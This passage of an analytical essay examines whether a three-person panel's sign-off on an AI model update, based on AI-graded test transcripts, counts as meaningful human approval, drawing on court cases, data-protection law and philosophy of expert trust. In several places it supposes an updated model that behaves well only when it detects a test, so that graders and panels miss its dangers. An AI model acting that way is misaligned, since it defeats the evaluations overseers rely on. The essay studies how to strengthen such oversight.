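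In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court lists what was wrong with the arbitral award. The arbitrator, Jeanniot, had cited a scholarly article that nobody could find and three court decisions that did not exist. The decisions' reference numbers led to unrelated cases. He had also cited an arbitral award to show that a 30-day limit in a contract was valid, but Quebec's legal information service confirmed that it did not exist. The nearest real case concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code. The article, the three decisions and the cited award were the only authorities behind his own reasoning, as he cited the others only when summarising the parties' arguments.

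Sheehan could not annul the award for legal errors, because Quebec courts may not review the merits of an arbitral award. He could consider only whether the arbitrator had followed the procedure the parties had agreed on, which included a decision by the person they had selected. He found that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result. The case directly supports the second view because the award would have survived if Jeanniot had made equally bad legal mistakes by himself.

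Sheehan gave four grounds for barring an arbitrator from delegating the decision, and some apply to an AI approval better than others. One was the parties' freedom to choose who decides. That has little force if the developer alone appoints the panel, though it would matter if a regulator had picked the members for their expertise. Another was the secrecy of deliberations, which protects arbitrators from outside influence. This ground hardly applies to an AI approval, because outsiders have good reason to want more openness. A third, public confidence, does apply, since people who were promised a human check would feel cheated if a machine had done it.

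The ground that applies best is the Quebec Court of Appeal's observation, which Sheehan quoted, that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. A panel that has to explain in its own words why an update is safe may notice that no test lasted longer than ten minutes. If a model drafts the explanation, the panel loses that opportunity.

Sheehan did not object to arbitrators having help. They may use research assistants, clerks, translators and lawyers' notes, and consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. The health authority pointed to two cases in which Canada's Federal Court upheld decisions by immigration officers who used a tool called Chinook. He answered that the evidence in those cases showed the officer had made the decision. The immigration department describes Chinook as a spreadsheet-based display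 that assesses nothing, and says officers always review everything an applicant submitted.

An AI evaluator makes assessments, so it is more like a clerk who reads the whole file and tells the judge who was lying. Judges rely on clerks for much of their reading, but a judge who doubts a clerk's account can go back to the file. The panel can do the same only if it has access to the transcripts and time to read the ones that matter.

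Under the ruling, a court must weigh the nature of the breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the award. Sheehan thought that minimal use of AI, or use on a less important issue, might lead to a different result. He added that an appeal court, which asks whether a decision was correct or reasonable, might uphold it despite the breach. In this case the invented decisions were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably think that checking them would have made Jeanniot reconsider. Sheehan therefore concluded that the breach had probably affected the outcome significantly.

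That conclusion is generous to the claimants. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that some courts require the party opposing an award to show that the outcome would have been different. Sheehan cited a real Court of Appeal decision upholding a contractual limit of 120 days for giving notice of a claim, so an arbitrator who checked might have found real support for the same result. But Sheehan also mentioned an argument that another arbitrator had decided the same issue the other way, so a different outcome was possible.

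His view of delegation may well hold in other legal systems too. Mayer Brown notes that French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* finds the same principle in the guidelines of several arbitral institutions, the most explicit of which forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their personal mandate" to AI. American courts have not settled the question, and one dismissed LaPaglia v Valve on jurisdictional grounds without ruling on the claim that an arbitrator had used AI.

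### When the reasons come afterwards

Jeanniot has since given a different account. Mayer Brown quotes his statement to Global Arbitration Review that he drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted that he had not checked what it added. A comment posted under his name below *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), an article on the Quebec legal news site Droit-inc, is similar but does not mention AI. The commenter says that he wrote every line of the award alone, that the reasoning was complete before he added any references, and that his duty of reserve had kept him from telling the court this.

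Jeanniot's account is self-interested, and he gave it after he had lost. If it is true, though, the finding of delegation looks wrong. Sheehan inferred delegation from the invented authorities, on the balance of probabilities and without expert evidence. But a tool used only to supply references could have produced the same fake authorities as one that wrote the whole award. Sheehan's inference was reasonable on the evidence he had, but Jeanniot's account might have changed it.

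It would not necessarily have saved the award. By his own account, Jeanniot vouched for authorities he had never checked, so he approved them without judging them, even if he decided the outcome himself. He also seems to have looked for legal support only after making up his mind. If his reasoning really was complete without the authorities, nothing he found could have changed it. Working in that order defeats much of the purpose of writing reasons, at least where the outcome depends on the law.

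An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the panel decides to approve an update after an impressive demonstration, then orders the evaluation to complete the file. The panel has not delegated anything to the evaluator, because the evaluator's report did not influence the decision. But unless the demonstration was good evidence of safety, the panel has not properly weighed the matter either.

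Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted a defence much like Jeanniot's in its judgment T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer should waive fees for an autistic child's treatment. He asked ChatGPT questions, including whether autistic children were exempt from such fees, and copied the answers into his ruling. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had consulted the tool after reaching his decision and giving reasons for it, so it had not replaced him. But the Court required judges to disclose their use of AI, verify its output and keep it from replacing human reasoning, and it told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance.

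Unlike Jeanniot, the Cartagena judge disclosed his use of ChatGPT in the ruling and relied on real precedents. A reader could cross out the chatbot's answers and see that the remaining reasons supported the result. Removing the invented authorities from Jeanniot's award leaves his reading of the contract but no legal authority for his conclusion.

The same exercise is much harder on an AI panel. Without the AI-written tests, grades and summary, the three members have almost no reason to approve the update. They cannot say that they reached their view independently and used AI only to illustrate it, so they have to defend the way they used the AI evidence.

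### Whether a decision needs a mental process

In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), an Australian court considered whether an official had made a decision at all. A tax officer entered some details into a computer template, which generated a letter that he did not read before it went out. According to the letter, Pintarich could settle his debt, including the interest charge, by paying about A$839,000 by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office later claimed further interest and said that nobody had decided to waive it.

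Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never concluded that Pintarich should be excused from paying the interest, so there was no decision to enforce.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal meaning of a decision had to adapt to automated systems, which increasingly produce outcomes without a person considering each one. He also thought it would be unfair for an authority to send someone a clear official letter and later disown it by explaining what its officer had been thinking. The majority's rule allows this, so a government could automate its correspondence and then treat an inconvenient letter as not being a decision.

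Kerr's argument is strong where a citizen has relied on what an authority told him. It has less force for the red line, because the party relying on the sign-off would be the developer, which arranged the approval and knows how little thought went into it. The red line protects outsiders, who gain nothing when an unread report is treated as approved. The majority's approach therefore suits the red line better than it suited Pintarich. It requires little, however, since panel members who sign because of a launch date have still concluded that they should. It would rule out approvals that a system issues in the panel's name, but probably not those of a careless panel.

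An American lawsuit, Kisting-Leung v Cigna, may test a stricter standard. The plaintiffs allege that the health insurer used an algorithm called PxDx to compare patients' diagnoses with lists of approved treatments, and that its doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Citing press reports, they allege that Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this and says PxDx is a simple tool for sorting routine claims.

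In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of the suit and let others continue. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the doctors had behaved this way. But the judge found it plausible that Cigna had misread its own insurance plans, which promised that a medical director would determine whether treatment was medically necessary. If the plaintiffs prove their case, it will show that when a plan promises a named professional's judgment, that professional's signature may not be enough.

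The plaintiffs' figures are 1.2 seconds for each of 300,000 denials, or 100 hours in total. The invented panel's three members, with an hour each, have slightly less time per item, about 1.1 seconds for each of the 10,000 transcripts. The comparison is too favorable to Cigna in one respect, because each denial was a separate decision about a patient, while the transcripts are all evidence for a single decision. A panel can reasonably make that decision from a sample if it chooses the sample well.

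### A counterfactual test

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for human control when a machine does much of the work. The paper is mainly about weapons and self-driving cars. The tracking condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and to accept that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

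The invented approval process would fail the tracking condition if the update would go ahead whether or not the updated model had a dangerous fault. It would fail the tracing condition if nobody at the company understood what kinds of danger the grader tended to miss. But a process could meet both conditions without any approver, for example if an automated gate reliably blocked dangerous updates and the engineer who designed it understood it thoroughly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were describing control over a system, while the red line also requires a human to approve.

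Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition can be narrowed to the approver by asking whether the approver would have refused if the merits had been different. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people are responsible for what they do when they act from a process of their own that responds to reasons. On this account, responsibility depends on how that process would have responded, whatever other people would have done. The panel's approval of the update could therefore be its own judgment even if the chief executive secretly planned to overrule any refusal.

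The test can be made more exact for a panel that knows only what the report tells it. Let s be the chance that the report warns about a dangerous update, and f the chance that it warns about a safe one. Let a be the chance that the panel refuses after a warning, and b the chance that it refuses after a clean report. The panel then refuses a dangerous update with probability sa + (1 − s)b and a safe one with probability fa + (1 − f)b. Subtracting the second from the first gives

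difference in refusal rates = (s − f) × (a − b)

A rubber-stamping panel refuses equally often whatever the report contains, so it refuses safe updates as often as dangerous ones. The same is true of even a conscientious panel if warnings appear as often in reports on safe updates as in reports on dangerous ones. A panel can therefore weigh its evidence carefully and still have no effect on safety, because the evidence doesn't distinguish safe updates from dangerous ones.

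Suppose reports contain warnings for 60 per cent of dangerous updates and 10 per cent of safe ones. A panel that always follows the reports will stop the same percentages, a difference of 50 percentage points. A panel that refuses after 90 per cent of warnings and 5 per cent of clean reports will stop 56 per cent of dangerous updates and 13.5 per cent of safe ones, a difference of 42.5 points. The first panel does better by this measure, although it has delegated its decision.

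So the simple version of the test detects rubber-stamping but not delegation. To detect delegation, the test has to keep the recommendation the same but weaken the support for it. For example, the report might still recommend approval but disclose on its fourth page that every test lasted five minutes, although the updated model will work unsupervised for days. A panel that has delegated the decision will still sign, while one that is relying on the report will ask about the gap and refuse if nobody can explain it.

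A regulator can't rerun a past meeting with a worse report, but it could give the panel a deliberately flawed one and see how the panel responds. A panel might also lower safety by overriding sound recommendations, as the figures above show. Supporters of the second view must assume that approvers will catch enough unsupported recommendations to make up for the sound ones they reject.

### Whether a senior official could comply

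The obvious objection is that no senior official works through all the evidence personally, which is also the starting point for defenders of the first view. Developers could fairly complain about a standard that applied only to them.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a version of this objection in United States v Raddatz (1980). Herman Raddatz, facing a firearms charge, wanted his statements to the authorities kept out of evidence. He said officers had promised to drop the case if he cooperated. A magistrate, a junior judicial officer, heard the witnesses, believed the officers and recommended against him. Federal law required the district judge to decide afresh any findings a party objected to. The judge considered the transcript and the objections, heard oral argument, and accepted the recommendation without hearing the witnesses again.

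The Supreme Court upheld this procedure by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Congress had required a fresh determination but not a fresh hearing. The judge could give the magistrate's findings as much weight as he thought they deserved, because he remained free to reject them or recall the witnesses. The dissenters were troubled that a judge could decide which witnesses were telling the truth without seeing any of them.

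Raddatz shows that a judge can weigh a matter personally while relying heavily on someone else's work. The judge did not redo the magistrate's work, but he had the full record and could reopen any part of it. Unlike the invented panel, he also had help from Raddatz's lawyer, who had a strong motive to find the weak points in the magistrate's findings and point them out, so the judge could concentrate on those.

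A developer could copy much of this by giving the panel access to every transcript and appointing someone to contest the report. If that person challenged 20 grades, each panel member could read all 20 transcripts in an hour, at three minutes each, and decide those grades afresh. The meeting would need more than an hour to allow for argument, but no one would have to read 10,000 transcripts. A busy minister could manage that for a decision of this importance.

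The analogy with Raddatz is weaker when the evidence may mislead. The judge had to decide whether to believe police officers or a defendant, a familiar kind of question, and both sides had questioned the witnesses. If the updated model behaves well only when it detects a test, neither the objector nor the panel will find anything to challenge in its transcripts. Approvers who know this is a serious possibility and have no evidence against it have good reason to refuse.

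## The view that human involvement must meet set conditions

On the third view, human involvement counts if the person has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. This is stricter than Kagan's test for the telephone fund, under which the FCC only had to keep the power to refuse. It is also easier to inspect than a duty to weigh the matter personally. A regulator can find out whether three people had access to the transcripts, time to read some of them, and permission to refuse, but it cannot see whether they really weighed a report.

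Most of the existing conditions come from data-protection law. When legislators restrict decisions made by machines alone, an organisation can evade the restriction by having an employee click "confirm" and calling the decision human.

### Token involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

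In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities rejected a literal reading of the word "solely", which would make the article easy to avoid, and warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

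Britain has since put the idea into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added in 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). It expects the human to:

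- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The organisation should also keep a record of how the human took part. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026 and appears not to have published a final version yet.

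The draft also excludes some involvement that an AI developer might want to count. Designing or building the system does not qualify, because it happens long before the decision. By this standard, the model's approvals in Chen and colleagues' study had no meaningful human involvement, although people had written the monitor's rules. The review must also come before anyone applies the decision, so a sign-off at public release would come too late for earlier in-house use.

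The ICO's draft also excludes occasional spot checks, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. If someone checks only a sample of job applications, for example, the machine alone decides the rest. This exclusion is harder to transfer to the panel, which makes one decision about one update, with the 10,000 transcripts as evidence. Reading a sample of the evidence is a reasonable way to make a single decision.

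How the panel chooses its sample still matters, as the regulator's findings on recruitment show. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers said their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates themselves, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager reads the green candidates' answers and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The regulator counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a trained person with full access and authority clicked to reject each candidate.

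A panel member with an hour to spare would probably do something similar and read the transcripts the grader flagged as worrying. That would catch false alarms but miss any dangerous transcript among the thousands the grader passed, which is the more serious mistake for the red line. The panel should therefore draw some of its sample from those transcripts, even though most of them will be dull.

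### What the reviewer must be able to examine

California's privacy regulator has written a shorter definition of human involvement. Businesses must follow its rules from January 2027 if they use automated technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions. A business falls outside the rules if a human is involved, which means the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

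The requirement about other information is the hardest for the panel to meet. A hiring manager can compare a candidate's score with a CV, an interview and a reference, none of which the scoring tool produced. The panel has only the 12-page report. The natural comparison would be with the transcripts, which record what the updated model did. If the transcripts count as other information, the panel did not meet the requirement, because it approved the update without them. Even the transcripts are not wholly independent, because an AI agent chose the situations in which the model was tested.

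Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers both the design of the system and the conduct of the person overseeing it. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. This provision is rather weak, since people who know about the bias may still over-rely on the machine.

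The same article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Apart from some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The three panel members do not provide that kind of protection, because they all read the same summary and anything it leaves out misleads all three.

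These duties do not apply yet. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Clubic, a French technology site, the law postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

American medical law comes closest to the panel's difficulty because it addresses software that makes recommendations. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if the clinician can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and so does not have to rely primarily on them. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers explain the software's logic in plain language, describe the data behind it and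 the results of clinical validation, and point out when patient information is missing. The FDA has treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption because a clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. In January 2026 it revised the guidance to be more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but the clinician must still be able to review the basis.

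The FDA is unusual in treating lack of time as a reason review fails. The data-protection tests imply that a reviewer needs more time than the doctors in Kisting-Leung allegedly took, but set no minimum.

For the panel, an equivalent of the FDA's list would include the grader's instructions, its error rate on transcripts that people had graded separately, the kinds of situation the tests left out, and a link from each conclusion to the transcripts behind it. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a doctor who doubts a recommendation can examine the patient and consult published treatment guidelines, while the panel has no agreed body of knowledge about which behaviours in a test predict danger later.

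### When the score is already the decision

All of these tests concern the person who signs. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice instead asked whether the machine's output was itself the decision.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

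In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU applied the three conditions of Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's software produced the probability automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a bank which received an insufficient score refused the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, and because it played a "determining role" in the lending, producing it was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

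The judges also explained that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could treat its score as mere preparation and avoid Article 22 altogether. OQ would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She might have that right against the bank, but the bank generally did not have the information.

SCHUFA conflicts with Kagan's view that the FCC's approval counted no matter how rarely the agency changed the figures. The banks' habit of following the score was central to the Luxembourg court's ruling, although every bank was free to lend to whomever it liked. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the judges relied on the referring court's description of this habit. A lender that often departed from the score might get a different result.

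Suppose the hypothetical panel approves almost every update that a report recommends. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the AI evaluators have already made the decision once the report is finished, before the panel meets. The panel's sign-off would not satisfy a rule requiring human approval, however much authority the panel had.

This solution is flawed because the approval rate does not measure how much the panel deferred. If 95 per cent of the recommended updates are safe, a panel that judges every one correctly will follow the recommendation 95 per cent of the time. This was not a problem for the judges, because a person refused by a bank has an interest in an explanation and a chance to object even when the refusal was right. It matters a great deal for the red line, where a careful panel with a good evaluator would count as having made no decision.

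The rate is also hard to measure. Banks handle enough loan applications for a pattern to emerge, while a panel may see only a few major updates a year. If b is the panel's chance of refusing an update after a clean report, it will approve n such updates in a row with probability

(1 − b)ⁿ

if each decision is independent. A panel that refuses half of all updates with clean reports would still approve four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. After 20 straight approvals, a regulator could rule out a refusal rate above about 14 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence, which leaves room for a fairly independent panel.

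The evaluation chain also has more than one machine. SCHUFA passed one score to one bank, but the panel's summary depends on the grades, and the grades depend on the tests. If relying strongly on an earlier output makes that output the decision, the same argument applies to each earlier step, until the decision belongs to the agent that chose the test situations. The grading seems the most sensible place to stop, because the grader determines whether each behaviour counts as dangerous and the summary mostly reports the totals.

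The CJEU's concern about missing information is the one that applies best to AI-assisted evaluation. A developer might buy its grader from another company. If a panel member then asks how the grader treats ambiguous transcripts, the developer may not know, and the supplier may say that the method is secret. Duties that fall only on the panel cannot fix this. A rule modelled on SCHUFA would put a duty to explain on whoever built the evaluator and knows the answer.

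### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR so far. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the EDPB, the EU's joint board of regulators, reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems automatically blocked drivers' accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Drivers could not earn through Uber while blocked. Uber has appealed and says it has never automated a permanent deactivation.

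The size of the fine shows that regulators will enforce Article 22, but an approver can learn very little from the decision about how much involvement is enough. The French regulator, the CNIL, worked with the Dutch one on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the reason for the finding as "the complete absence of human intervention". An authority that finds no human involvement does not need to specify what a person would have had to do. The panel's three members, by contrast, were in the room and signed. If Uber proves on appeal that staff reviewed the permanent deactivations, the judges may have to consider whether those reviews were meaningful.

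An earlier Dutch case was more informative. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, explains that four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The burden of proof mattered because Uber held the records, and the drivers could hardly have shown what its reviewers knew.

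Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. At present, a company that claims to need an automated decision for a contract may lose if a human could have made the decision equally well. Under the proposal, a human alternative would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, whose study for the European Trade Union Institute is the subject of the Netzpolitik article, conclude that this change would have strengthened Uber's position against its drivers.

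National governments seem to have been less keen. A draft compromise from early 2026 appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The governments announced their full negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). On 24 November, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has also adopted a position, so the present text still applies. Even if adopted, the Commission's change would leave the tests for token involvement much as they are, because it concerns when a company may decide without a human.

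### The conditions applied to the panel

The table applies the conditions to the invented panel. "Unknowable" means that the ordinary record of the meeting would not settle the matter.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to alter the outcome (ICO, California) | Met | The update cannot go ahead without the panel, assuming that its members can refuse without losing their jobs |
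| Involvement before the decision takes effect (ICO) | Met | The panel signs before the developer applies the update |
| Understanding of the system's logic and limits (ICO, AI Act) | Unknowable | The record does not show whether any member knows what the grader tends to miss |
| Consideration of the relevant data (ICO, EU guidelines) | Unmet | The members had a summary and none of the 10,000 transcripts |
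| Analysis of other relevant information (California) | Unmet | They had nothing to compare the report with |
| Ability to review the basis independently (FDA) | Unmet | Even with full access, they could have read only 60 transcripts in the hour |
| Awareness of automation bias (AI Act) | Unknowable | Training records might show that the members had heard of it, but not that they resisted it |
| Real influence on the result (ICO, EU guidelines) | Unknowable | One approval does not reveal whether they would have refused a worse report |
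| An outcome that the report does not settle in almost all cases (CJEU) | Unknowable | One meeting gives no rate, and a few meetings give a very uncertain one |
| A record of how the human took part (ICO) | Unmet | The file contains one report, one hour and three signatures |

The panel meets the condition of formal power, which the developer can easily grant. The developer could fix most of the unmet conditions by giving the members access to the transcripts and a week to study them. What the members did with their power is largely unknowable, so the result depends on who has to prove it. If the developer had the burden of proof, as Uber did in the drivers' case, it would have to keep the members' written questions, record past refusals, and perhaps show how the panel had reacted to a deliberately flawed report.

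### Why the rules do not reach technical approvals

None of these laws would govern the panel's decision. Articles 22 and 22A protect individuals from decisions about them, and an update to a model is not a decision about any particular person. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing but not the testing of AI models. The American medical rule applies to advice for clinicians. Legislators would have to write the conditions into a new law.

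Copying the wording would not be enough, because data-protection law depends heavily on complaints from people who know a decision has hurt them. OQ knew she had been refused the loan, and Uber's drivers knew they could not log in. When a panel approves a faulty model, the people at risk receive no refusal and may learn of the fault only after it has done harm. An inspector would therefore have to check the conditions without waiting for a complaint.

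The consequences of failing the test also differ. The ICO lets a British employer whose managers rubber-stamp rejections keep the process fully automated if it applies the legal safeguards for automated decisions. The Beijing red line includes no such alternative, so developers would have much more reason to argue for a lenient reading of "meaningful".

The conditions also assume that a competent person with the right information could make the decision well. That is true in the ICO's own example, in which a personnel manager looks at clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness. It may not be true when a panel is judging a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. If nobody knows what the grader misses, the panel cannot be trained to look for it, so the panel could meet every condition in the table and still be unable to spot a dangerous update.

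The American medical rule at least covers recommendations that the clinician cannot check. If the clinician cannot review the basis for a recommendation, the software loses its exemption and the FDA may regulate it as a medical device, which can require the manufacturer to show that it is safe and effective. An equivalent rule for AI approvals would let a panel rely on a grader it could not check, but only after someone had tested the grader.

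## The view that reliance is sound when the source has been vetted

The American rule for medical software can shift the checking to someone else when a clinician cannot do it. On the fourth view, relying on someone else's checking is an ordinary part of good judgment, so the panel's approval is sound if its members had good grounds for trusting the grader, whether or not they read any transcripts.

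### Believing what one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig made the classic case for this kind of trust in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, but he had no evidence of his own for either belief. He argued that a person can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to think someone else has good evidence for it, even if they lack that evidence themselves and could not understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, he thought, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known.

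John Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A patient whose doctors disagree has a hard choice, but will do worse by reading a little medicine and self-diagnosing than by choosing which doctor to trust.

The panel's figures support him. Reading 60 of the 10,000 transcripts gave its members only about a 6 per cent chance of finding any of 10 dangerous ones. A grader that reads all 10,000 and detects only half of the dangerous ones has about a 99.9 per cent chance of flagging at least one, if its misses are unrelated to each other. Members who ignored the report and relied on their own reading would be more independent but much less informed.

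Hardwig required, however, that a chain of appeals to authority end with somebody who has the evidence. The panel trusts the summary, which depends on the grades, and it is debatable whether a grader "has" evidence in the way a doctor does. The panel can avoid that question by treating the grader as an instrument. The chain then ends with the engineers, who know how often the grader is wrong because they compared its grades with people's grades for the same transcripts. If nobody made that comparison, the panel has no good reason to trust the grades.

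Hardwig was also writing about belief, while approval is a decision. If the panel accepts a finding that 10 transcripts in 10,000 were dangerous, it still has to decide whether that is too many. Skill at spotting danger does not qualify the grader to judge how much danger the public should accept. The panel can therefore defer completely on the finding and still make the decision itself, but it has to notice when a report's recommendation to approve combines the two.

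Philosophers disagree about how far deference should go. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends belief on authority as compatible with the modern value of autonomy. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that people who serve as experts should still aim to think for themselves. This may apply to the panel. If the public relies on the panel's members as experts on AI safety, they have less excuse for deferring than a patient does.

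### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman objected that Hardwig made the layperson's trust sound blind. He asked what a novice could find out about two experts who disagree. A juror who did not see a crime can still learn whether each eyewitness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, the panel could find out whether the grader opened every file and how it performs on transcripts with known answers.

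Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that a novice can use. The first is the experts' arguments. A novice may not follow the technical points but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply. This is weak evidence about a language model, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, whether or not its grade was right. The model's explanation may also have little to do with how it reached the grade. Agenda papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the evidence rules of the American federal courts, include an article about an image system that learned to identify horses by a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. If that system had explained its answers by describing manes and hooves, the explanation would have sounded convincing but been false.

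The second kind is agreement from other experts. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add no evidence by repeating the guru's opinion. Suppose one proposed update in ten is dangerous, and a grader gives clean reports on 90 per cent of safe updates and 20 per cent of dangerous ones. After one clean report, the chance that the update is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. A clean report from a second grader, equally accurate but with independent errors, lowers it to about 0.5 per cent. If the second grader always repeats the first, the chance stays at about 2.4 per cent.

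A novice can also consult people who can judge expertise, or check the credentials they award. For an AI grader, the nearest equivalents are benchmark scores and tests by an outside body. Hardwig would reply that a panel consulting such a body has only lengthened its chain of trust. The longer chain is acceptable if the body tested the grader against human judgments, but an appraisal by another AI system would raise the same question about that system.

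Goldman's fourth kind of evidence concerns interests and biases. A grader earns no fee, but the developer that chose it and wrote its criteria usually wants the update approved. The developer could try five graders and submit the report from whichever found the fewest problems. The panel should therefore ask how many evaluations the developer ran, as well as what the submitted one found.

The fifth is the expert's track record. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse, and a novice who cannot follow the calculation can still look at the sky on the right day. AI evaluators can build a record quickly by grading thousands of transcripts with known answers in an afternoon, while a surgeon may need years. But a clean record, like the panel's run of approvals, has to be long to prove much. If its misses are independent, a grader would have to catch about 300 dangerous transcripts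 in a row before the panel could rule out a miss rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This test would be an independent check only if somebody had established its correctness without trusting any AI evaluator in the chain, so people would first have to confirm that all 300 transcripts were dangerous.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that human experts have much the same biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. So a well-tested AI grader could be a better source than an experienced reviewer whose accuracy nobody has measured.

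Goldman proposes judging the experts when one cannot judge the issue, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem as he framed it. The panel faces a more basic difficulty because it has only one report, while Goldman's novice has two experts to compare. A developer could fix that by commissioning a second evaluation from a team with no stake in the update.

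### How American courts vet experts

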